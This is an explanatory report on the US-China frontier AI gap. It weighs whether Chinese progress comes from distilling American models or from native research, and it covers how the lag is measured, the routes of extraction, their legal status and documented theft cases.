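# Can China Close the Frontier AI Gap by Learning from American Models, or Does It Need Its Own Research?

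## How frontier models are made and what the dispute is about

Frontier AI models are the most capable models at a given date. As of December 2026, American companies make them, and Chinese companies make the closest rivals, which are some months behind on most measures. Since early 2025, American officials and AI companies have argued that Chinese developers came this close largely through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Chinese officials call distillation a standard technique, and some analysts give at least as much credit to Chinese engineering and research. If distillation explains most of the progress, cutting off Chinese developers' access to American models would slow them considerably. If it doesn't, the effect would be much smaller. Distillation helps with some steps in building a model and hardly at all with others, so settling the dispute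 depends partly on understanding those steps.

### From text to a finished model

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to continue a text. The program cuts the text into tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training means adjusting the weights until the model produces useful text.

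Developers begin with pre-training, in which they start from random weights and run the model over several trillion words of text, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). (Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.) At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training program computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A *p* of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a *p* of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning end up in the weights because they all help with prediction. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or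 follow instructions.

Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic on a far smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with the kind of answer the developer wants. These answers may come from paid experts, the developer's own earlier model or a competitor's model. Distillation fits most naturally at this stage. A team asks a strong model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

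In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at tasks instead of copying examples. A program or another model can grade these tasks, such as writing software that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers rely on RL to teach models to solve long problems. Models trained this way usually write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that comes before the answer. American providers now mostly hide these traces, which a competitor could use to train a model more effectively than with the answers alone.

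Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026, suggests how much the later stages can add. Moonshot built it on the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and the main difference is substantially more RL across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Agent Arena, a leaderboard that scores models from real users' working sessions, Kimi's margin over the average model rose from 0.9% to 5.1%, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Moonshot also changed part of the model's internal design, so RL may not account for all of the improvement.

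After training, the developer serves the model, which means running it on chips in a data centre every time a user sends a request. Training, experiments and serving all need computing power, or compute, and they compete for the same chips. Experiments take a larger share than an outsider might expect, because most ideas fail and a team has to try many of them at small scale before it risks a long training run. Efficiency also matters, so effective compute is defined as compute multiplied by how efficiently a developer uses it. American companies have the advantage in raw compute because the United States restricts exports of some of the most advanced chips to China.

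### Access to answers and access to weights

Most businesses reach a model through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection through which a customer's software sends text and receives the model's answer. The provider charges by the token and keeps the weights on its own machines. Moonshot was charging $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its new model when Willison (2026) tried it in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At those prices, a customer could have the model read that 75,000-word novel for about 20 cents and write one of the same length for a dollar.

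A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model without the provider, alter it and build on it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Toner says the leading American models are also several terabytes, and points out that a thief who obtained such a file would have the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API for twelve days, then made it an open-weight model on 4 November by letting anyone download the weights.

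A customer with API access gets only the model's output. Distillation turns that output into training material, but it cannot give the customer the model itself. According to Toner, it lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of building its own model. The technique itself is normal practice. Google researchers introduced it under this name in 2015, and Google uses it to make the smaller, cheaper Gemini Flash models from its larger ones. Academics often distil commercial models for research. The companies mostly tolerate this, but they object to unauthorised distillation, which breaks a provider's terms or gets round its limits on access. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing ones.

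Distillation is one kind of extraction, which means any gain in ability that a developer gets from a rival's models or secrets, lawfully or not. Other kinds include stealing a rival's weights and copying a training method from its internal messages. Native research, by contrast, means the methods, data and engineering that a country's developers produce without a rival's models or secrets.

### The companies

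Three American companies lead. Anthropic's strongest public model is Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's is GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has the Gemini 4 family. Meta, with Muse Wonder, and SpaceXAI, with Grok, also compete. Which model comes first depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first on 3 December, using an index that combines many benchmarks. *AI大模型周榜* (ifeng, 2026) reports a ranking by users' blind votes for the week to 22 November, in which Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. Both rankings cover only released models, or the public frontier, and the laboratories have stronger models that they have not released.

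The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led the world's open-weight models on 3 December by Raschka's measure. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) describes a ranking of 8 December in which MiniMax's MiniMax-M4 placed highest among all Chinese models. Alibaba has Qwen4-Max, Tencent has Hy4, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has GLM-5.4. DeepSeek is the best known of these companies abroad. Its V4.1 Flash was one of the two leading open-weight models in late October, according to the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). StepFun, a smaller company, matters here mainly because American agencies have named it in their accusations.

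### The course of the dispute

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with an unusually low reported training cost, and OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described distillation campaigns they had detected on their services. In an April memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused mainly China-based actors of copying American models on an industrial scale. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July but got no concrete commitments, according to the Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun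 and Z.ai, which a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed as an attack on China's development. The two governments still agreed that month to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Their presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

### Two claims about extraction

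The US government argues that extraction is the main reason the gap narrowed. Much of the cost of frontier research goes into finding out what works, including what a good solution to a hard problem looks like. A finished model's answers contain part of that knowledge, and anyone who can get an account can buy them by the million tokens. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The American model solves the problem once, and the Chinese team keeps the solution and trains on it. Developers short of chips have the most to gain. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the three agencies as writing in September that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese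 AI firms*, they added that DeepSeek's famous training cost leaves out the price of the distilled data. A follower can also return to each new American model, as the agencies accuse Moonshot of doing with Anthropic's Fable 5 while it was developing Kimi K3. If this account is right, the lag is short because Chinese developers can quickly copy the abilities of new American models.

The opposing view is that extraction is one aid among several and cannot get a country to the frontier. A model's answers are of little use to a developer that lacks a good base model to train on them, the chips to train it, or engineers who can keep a large RL run stable. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason China follows so quickly, and warns against making policy as if Chinese advances rested only on theft. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters much the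 same, and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as the other factors. American companies also sell API access across much of the world, yet very few countries have produced models as strong as China's, which suggests that access alone is not enough. Distillation also requires a teacher model that already exists, which limits its use in advancing the frontier. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had trained a Chinese model on answers from OpenAI's o1, cautioned in 2024 that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

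The public evidence is not enough to tell which of these views is right. American companies can count the suspicious requests that reach their servers, but they cannot see what a Chinese developer did with the answers or how good its model would have been without them. The Chinese developers are better placed to know but have little reason to publish it. Reuters' sources on both sides spoke anonymously, and Toner concedes that it is unclear from public information how much distillation contributed.

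The question the two sides are arguing about is also ambiguous. Explaining China's progress so far means comparing the actual models with the ones Chinese developers would have built without using American models' outputs. Even then, calling extraction "the main reason" could mean that it contributed more than any other single factor, or that the gap would not have narrowed without it, which is a much stronger claim. It may not be possible to divide the credit neatly, because the factors interact. A teacher model's answers are more useful to a team with good engineers and plenty of chips.

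The record so far only partly shows whether a follower can close the gap by extraction. Much depends on whether American companies keep selling access, how much of their models' reasoning they hide, and whether a model can learn the next important abilities from another model's text. If extraction had cut China's lag from two years to six months (the numbers are invented), it would be the main reason the gap had narrowed. It might still be unable to remove the last six months, because developers can't extract an ability until an American model has it. Kratsios's own position is close to this. In the April memorandum, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* summarises, he warned that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, but he also called it a fragile foundation to build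 on. It is also possible that extraction may have contributed rather little and that China could still catch up through its own research.

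## What "the gap" means and how wide it is

Estimates published in 2026 put China's lag at between about six weeks and about eight months. The gap changed during the year, but most of the spread comes from different tests and definitions, since the estimates disagree even about a single model. The choice of estimate matters because it determines how much Chinese progress there is to explain.

### Points, lags and forecasts

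The simplest measure of the gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and Claude Fable 5.2 had 368, a gap of 31 points. It is hard to tell whether 31 points is a lot, so most analysts convert scores into time.

The lag is usually measured as how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. Raschka found that the first released proprietary model to score at least 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days before the comparison. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so an estimate made in the week of a release is always favorable to the follower.

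The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes it from the backward-looking lag and notes that it is a forecast, which depends on assumptions about compute, talent and the pace of progress. The backward-looking lag is roughly the score gap divided by the leader's past speed, and the forward-looking lag is roughly the same gap divided by the follower's future speed. The two lags are equal only if those speeds are equal. Either lag can refer to the public frontier or to the true frontier, which includes unreleased models.

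The gap narrows when the lag shrinks from one round of releases to the next. It closes when the follower's best model matches the leader's best model at the time, and it stays closed only if the follower can also match the leader's next release. The follower overtakes the leader when it has an ability first. A gap can narrow for years without closing. Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open models, says these models are in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

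### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most careful long-run comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from more than 50 benchmarks. Averaging the scores would not work well, because no model has taken every test and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch borrows a method from human exams, item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Each model gets one number for its ability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, which is the ability needed to score 50%, and a slope, *s*, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

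1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

and a program searches for the values that best reproduce all the observed scores.

Percentage gaps can mislead, particularly on tests that the best models have nearly mastered. Suppose that two models have abilities of 155 and 160, and that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2 (the slope is invented). On a benchmark of difficulty 150, the models would score 73% and 88%. On one of difficulty 130, they would score 99.3% and 99.8%, and look equal. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3%, down from 9% in May. The same article cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of 2.7% in March. The two series evidently measure different things, and neither percentage converts into months without more information.

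Epoch converts ECI points into months by finding when the leading models first reached a given score. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. The American frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so the lag was about five months. The scores are uncertain, and Kimi K2.6's true value could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. To account for this, Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled data and treats an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Using this generous rule, Epoch found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, between January and late May 2026. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central score raised the average to six months.

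These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. That overlaps heavily with comparing Chinese models with American ones, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but it isn't the same. When Epoch AI compared the two countries directly, using scores up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag ranged from four months to 14, and every model at the frontier in that period was American. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the original GPT-4. Epoch had found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of only three months over almost the same period. Part of the difference probably comes from Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight but American, and part from the more generous matching rule.

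*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), estimates the gap using approximate values read off Epoch's chart. It puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. For scale, 26 points is slightly more than the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A later comparison in the same report has Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of 5 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also gives a gap of 5 points between open and closed models for 1 September. Epoch's scores shift a little whenever it adds data, so differences within one table are more reliable than differences between tables.

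The gap therefore narrowed a lot up to January 2025, then widened, then narrowed again without returning to its low point. Raschka puts R1 at 130 days behind when DeepSeek published its weights and Kimi K3 at only 95 days behind, although Kimi K3 was further behind in points. Differences between the indexes may explain some of this. But a lag in days also depends on how fast the leader was improving, so 3 points can take longer to gain in a slow period than 5 points in a fast one.

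### One model, several lags

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests instead of collecting published scores. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, gave each field equal weight and combined the results using item response theory. V4 matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek said that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months. CAISI noted that V4 looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish.

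Artificial Analysis's main index usually gives shorter lags than CAISI or Epoch. *How far behind is open-source AI?* charts lags on that index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeats CAISI's evaluation for a second Chinese model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the lag only for offensive cyber ability, partly by having models try to break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the newest result, from 8 December.

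| Chinese model (2026) | Test | American level it matched | Lag at release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Artificial Analysis main index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI's tests | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | Artificial Analysis main index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
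| Kimi K3, July | ECI (preliminary) | between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis main index | between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | AISI's new cyber ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | about 4 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November (weights) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1 months | Raschka |

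For each model, the Artificial Analysis figure is at most a little over half the other figure. The most likely reason is the mix of tasks in the index. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the main index's weight in July. Chinese developers are strong in these areas, which matter to paying customers. scaling01 therefore treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems fair. CAISI gives more weight to science, mathematics and cyber tasks. It is also part of a government that is a party to the dispute, although it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

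CAISI's scale gives some idea of how large the eight-month gap was. Every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released within a day or so of V4, scored 1,260 against V4's 800, so its odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

Narrower tests mostly give lags of four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier on a cyber version of the ECI. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In July, AISI estimated a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and it says that estimate has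 broadly held.

Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months, using data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks models can complete by how long they take a person. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so the leader can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.1 times as long. The difference in what the models can do can therefore grow even if the lag stays constant.

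### Level in coding and behind elsewhere

Kimi K3 shows why a single lag figure is not very informative. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it promptly beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's front-end coding tests. According to scaling01, it also matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. On these tasks, the lag was zero or slightly negative.

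On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The cyber results were worse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models try to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the top American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the top American models reached step 28.5.

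By July, China had caught up in some kinds of coding but trailed by more than half a year in at least one other field. An overall figure of about five months averages abilities that range from level to far behind. The versions of item response theory that Epoch and CAISI use make that figure even less informative, because they assume that one number captures a model's ability, which suits an uneven model poorly. Catching up in coding doesn't close the overall gap, but it is important because coding is a large part of what customers pay for and of what AI researchers do.

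The weak areas can also change. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three months later and matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three new ranges, though neither model completed the hardest one.

### Tuning to the tests

Developers know which public benchmarks customers and journalists look at. They can train on similar problems or keep whichever version of a model scores best, and test questions can end up in the training data by accident. All of these raise the score more than they raise general ability. If they affect a follower's scores more than the leader's, the gap looks smaller than it is. Private tests reduce this problem because developers can't prepare for questions they have never seen.

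*How far behind are open models?* puts open models roughly four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Epoch also cites weaker performance on private tests as a reason its own estimate may be too low.

Tuning probably makes Chinese models look somewhat better than they are, but CAISI's results can't show by how much. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The wider gap on the private test could reflect tuning, but OpenAI's own small model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored almost the same as V4 on both tests, with 73% and 41%. Unless OpenAI had tuned its small model to the same extent, much of the widening must come from PortBench being harder and so separating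 the models better. The comparison of 17 benchmarks may have the same problem if its private tests are also the harder ones.

Moonshot's choice of benchmarks had a similar effect without any tuning. It published 35 results for Kimi K3, 24 of them for vision or agent tasks. None tested cyber ability or serious mathematics, where outside evaluators later found the model weakest. Even on this selection, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 benchmarks.

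### Unreleased models and the lag ahead

All these lags measure the distance to models that the evaluators could test. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, although it may not have been exactly the version launched on 7 April. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has nearly the same ECI, on 9 June, three and a half months after staff got Mythos Preview. A Chinese model four months behind the public frontier would therefore have been more than seven months behind what Anthropic had internally.

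This calculation is not entirely fair because it compares a released Chinese model with an unreleased American one, and Chinese companies have unreleased models too. The true gap is wider than the public one only if American companies hold their models back for longer. scaling01 thinks they do, partly because they test more thoroughly for safety, and suggests that this could add another month to the gap, though outsiders can't check this.

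Forecasts are even less certain. In July scaling01 fitted straight lines to each country's best ECI scores to estimate when China would reach 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview. The central estimate was 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. On Moonshot's own trend, the date was 23 December 2026. Its Kimi K3 was about 5.5 points short, and Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so it needed about five more months. scaling01 also predicted that Chinese models would never catch up on the ECI but would overtake American ones on Artificial Analysis's main index in late 2027. Because the predictions from the two indexes conflict, neither is strong evidence about who will eventually lead.

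The March date may already look too late. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores above Claude Fable 5, whose ECI is within about a point of Mythos Preview's. But Artificial Analysis's indexes have consistently rated Chinese models more favorably than the ECI has, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may not do as well on the ECI.

Extending a straight line also assumes that past conditions will continue. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 26 November that Z.ai had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, which might now slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The next day, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put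 the possible lag at up to nine months. A lag measured from past releases won't include such delays until the next American models are out and the Chinese ones are late.

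## The ways a follower can learn from a leader

A follower can learn from a leader in at least seven ways, and distillation is only one of them. They differ in what the follower gets, what it still has to build and how soon the gain becomes outdated. The table lists them in order, from those that are lawful in the United States to those that are crimes there.

| Route | What the follower gets | What it still has to build | How long the gain lasts | Standing under US law |
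|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published papers | Methods the leader chose to publish | Everything else | Years, but every rival has it too | Lawful |
| Hiring the leader's staff | Skill, and sometimes secrets | A laboratory with chips and data | Years for skill, often less for secrets | Lawful unless the recruit brings secrets |
| Using the leader's model as a research assistant | Labour, such as code and analysis | Its own model, with help | The help ends when access does | Lawful, or a breach of contract |
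| Distillation | Answers to train on | A base model and most of the training | Until the leader's models outgrow the answers | Often a breach of contract; arguably trade-secret theft or a computer crime |
| Stealing training data | Examples made by experts | A base model and the training | Until models master the material | Crime |
| Stealing algorithmic secrets | Methods for building models | The model itself | Weeks to years | Crime |
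| Stealing weights | A finished model | Little beyond somewhere to run it | Until the leader's next models | Crime |

Reading papers and hiring people for their skill do not count as extraction, because the follower takes neither a rival's model nor its secrets. The other five routes do, and so does hiring when the recruit brings a rival's secrets.

### How much each route leaves to do

Weights are the most complete thing a rival can steal, since they are the finished model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that weights can also reveal some of the methods behind a model. Those methods may not be enough for the thief to build the next model.

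Algorithmic secrets include model designs, training recipes and practical know-how. Toner notes that one may fit into a single sentence in an internal message. The RAND report cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. A rival that had learned the method before its publication could have improved every model it trained afterwards. But it would not have gained a model to run, and it would still have needed chips, data and engineers.

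The same report allows a rough estimate of how much compute such secrets could save. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer that stole a full year of those improvements could reach the same level with 1 / 2^(12/8), or about 35%, of the compute. In practice the saving would be smaller, since the follower will already have found or read about some of the methods. But the estimate leaves out the leader's failed experiments, which the thief doesn't have to repeat.

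A follower that steals training data avoids paying experts to write it. The follower still needs a capable base model, and the data loses its value once models can do the tasks in it.

Hiring is harder to classify because a researcher brings both skill and secrets to a new employer. Someone who has spent years training large models knows which approaches fail and can't forget that when changing jobs. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, says China's government has used both rewards, such as the Thousand Talents Program, and coercion to draw AI researchers to China. Lohn also argues that experience is becoming easier to steal. Companies now write down their working methods for AI agents to use, and a hacker can copy those files.

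A rival's model can also help without supplying training data. For example, an engineer might ask Claude to find a bug in training code. This help should become more valuable as AI does more of the work of AI research. Using a rival's model to grade answers falls somewhere between assistance and distillation, because the student model learns from the teacher model's judgements and need not copy its text. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes DeepSeek as having effectively used Claude to score answers for reinforcement learning.

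Some of what a follower learns is public. The RAND report cites the reasoning model as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. After OpenAI launched one, every other laboratory knew that the approach worked and was worth experimenting with.

Smuggled chips provide computing power but no knowledge of how to use it. A laboratory can use them for original research or for training on an American model's answers, so we can't tell from the chips alone which of the two explains its progress. Stealing a chip's design would be extraction, but Toner points out that a design is of limited use without access to a leading-edge factory, and Taiwan's TSMC runs most of these factories.

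### Contracts, secrets and crimes

American officials often call distillation theft, but its legal status is unsettled. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that most intellectual-property law fits it poorly. Copyright protects a model's code, which distillation doesn't copy, and it protects AI-generated text only when a person contributed enough to its authorship. Patent law is a poor fit because training on a model's answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method.

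It is hardest to say whether distillation violates trade-secret law. The law protects a secret only if the company makes reasonable efforts to keep it, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. The best counterargument is that thousands of coordinated accounts reveal more than any normal customer could learn. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a public website. Sokhansanj thinks that case doesn't apply to distillation, because it involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Toner is less sure, and suggests that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring secrets by improper means.

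Breaking a provider's terms is a breach of contract. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, that alone generally does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Using false accounts to get around a ban might violate it. Sokhansanj cites an appeals court decision upholding convictions for using other people's credentials to get past the login on a state website. The strongest criminal case would therefore concern how a Chinese developer got access, rather than what it did with the answers. Lohn, who testified in April, considered it uncertain whether hacking, copyright or espionage law covers distillation. Just Security adds that any indictment of people in China would be hard to enforce.

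Whether a method is legal is also a poor guide to how much a follower gains from it. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another. Chinese laboratories can also buy expert data. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk cites an August Forbes report that the six largest of them spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. That figure is an estimate from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, but even a fraction of it would buy a great deal of training material without theft.

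### The documented cases

In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner counts this as a theft of algorithmic secrets but does not attribute it to China. The incident shows that an outsider could reach such secrets, but it does not show whether a Chinese developer ever used them.

The case of Linwei Ding has a clearer link to China. Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The secrets listed concerned the systems used to train models and did not include model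 weights. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit China's government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He let the theft counts stand but described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

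Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that in October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, accusing them of taking part in the theft or supporting it. The case proves that a Google insider took valuable secrets for use in Chinese ventures. It doesn't explain why the gap has narrowed, since Zhisuan is not among the companies with near-frontier models.

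Mercor, an American company worth about $10 billion, hires specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for the leading AI laboratories. In March 2026 attackers reached it through a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of data and allegedly offered to sell it for $1 million. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* compares that price with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor pays its contractors every day. If the stolen data included much of the finished training data, a buyer would get months of the contractors' work for less than Mercor pays them in a day.

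Outsiders don't know whether any Chinese laboratory has the data stolen from Mercor. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that the company confirmed the attack but had not confirmed how much data the hackers took. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that Meta suspended its projects with Mercor and that OpenAI began investigating whether its training data had leaked. Kannegieter expects Chinese laboratories to go after the data, but this prediction isn't evidence that any of them has it.

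By early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told Congress that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal such weights. The claim comes from a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, and a belief among unnamed insiders is weak evidence. The lack of a confirmed case is also fairly weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a careful thief might leave no trace and a victim might keep quiet. An intelligence service could also use a stolen model without releasing it. Lohn sees a particular motive for theft when a company withholds a model with strong cyber abilities, as Anthropic was then doing with Mythos, because China couldn't test the model without stealing it. Such a theft would matter for security, but it wouldn't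 explain how well Chinese companies' released models score.

### Stolen weights against a year of questions

Suppose two rivals are both six months behind the leader and have the same chips and equally good engineers. One copies the weights of the leader's best model on the first day. The other can only buy answers from the leader's models for a year. The leader releases its next model in month nine.

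The thief immediately matches the leader at everything, including abilities that no benchmark measures, but still needs chips to run the model. If the file is 5.6 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro's, running one copy takes about 40 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Serving millions of customers would take far more. The rival with the account is still six months behind, although it can now use the leader's model as a very good research assistant.

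After six months, the thief has also been able to learn more from the leader's model than the customer has. It can read the full reasoning traces and the probability of every token, neither of which the leader sells, and nobody can cut off its access. It can use these to train a smaller model that suits its own chips. It can also continue training the stolen model, much as Moonshot added reinforcement learning to the base of Kimi K3, and might surpass the version that the leader released. The customer has meanwhile trained its own model on the answers it bought. This has probably shortened its lag, by an amount that depends on how well a model can learn abilities from another model's text.

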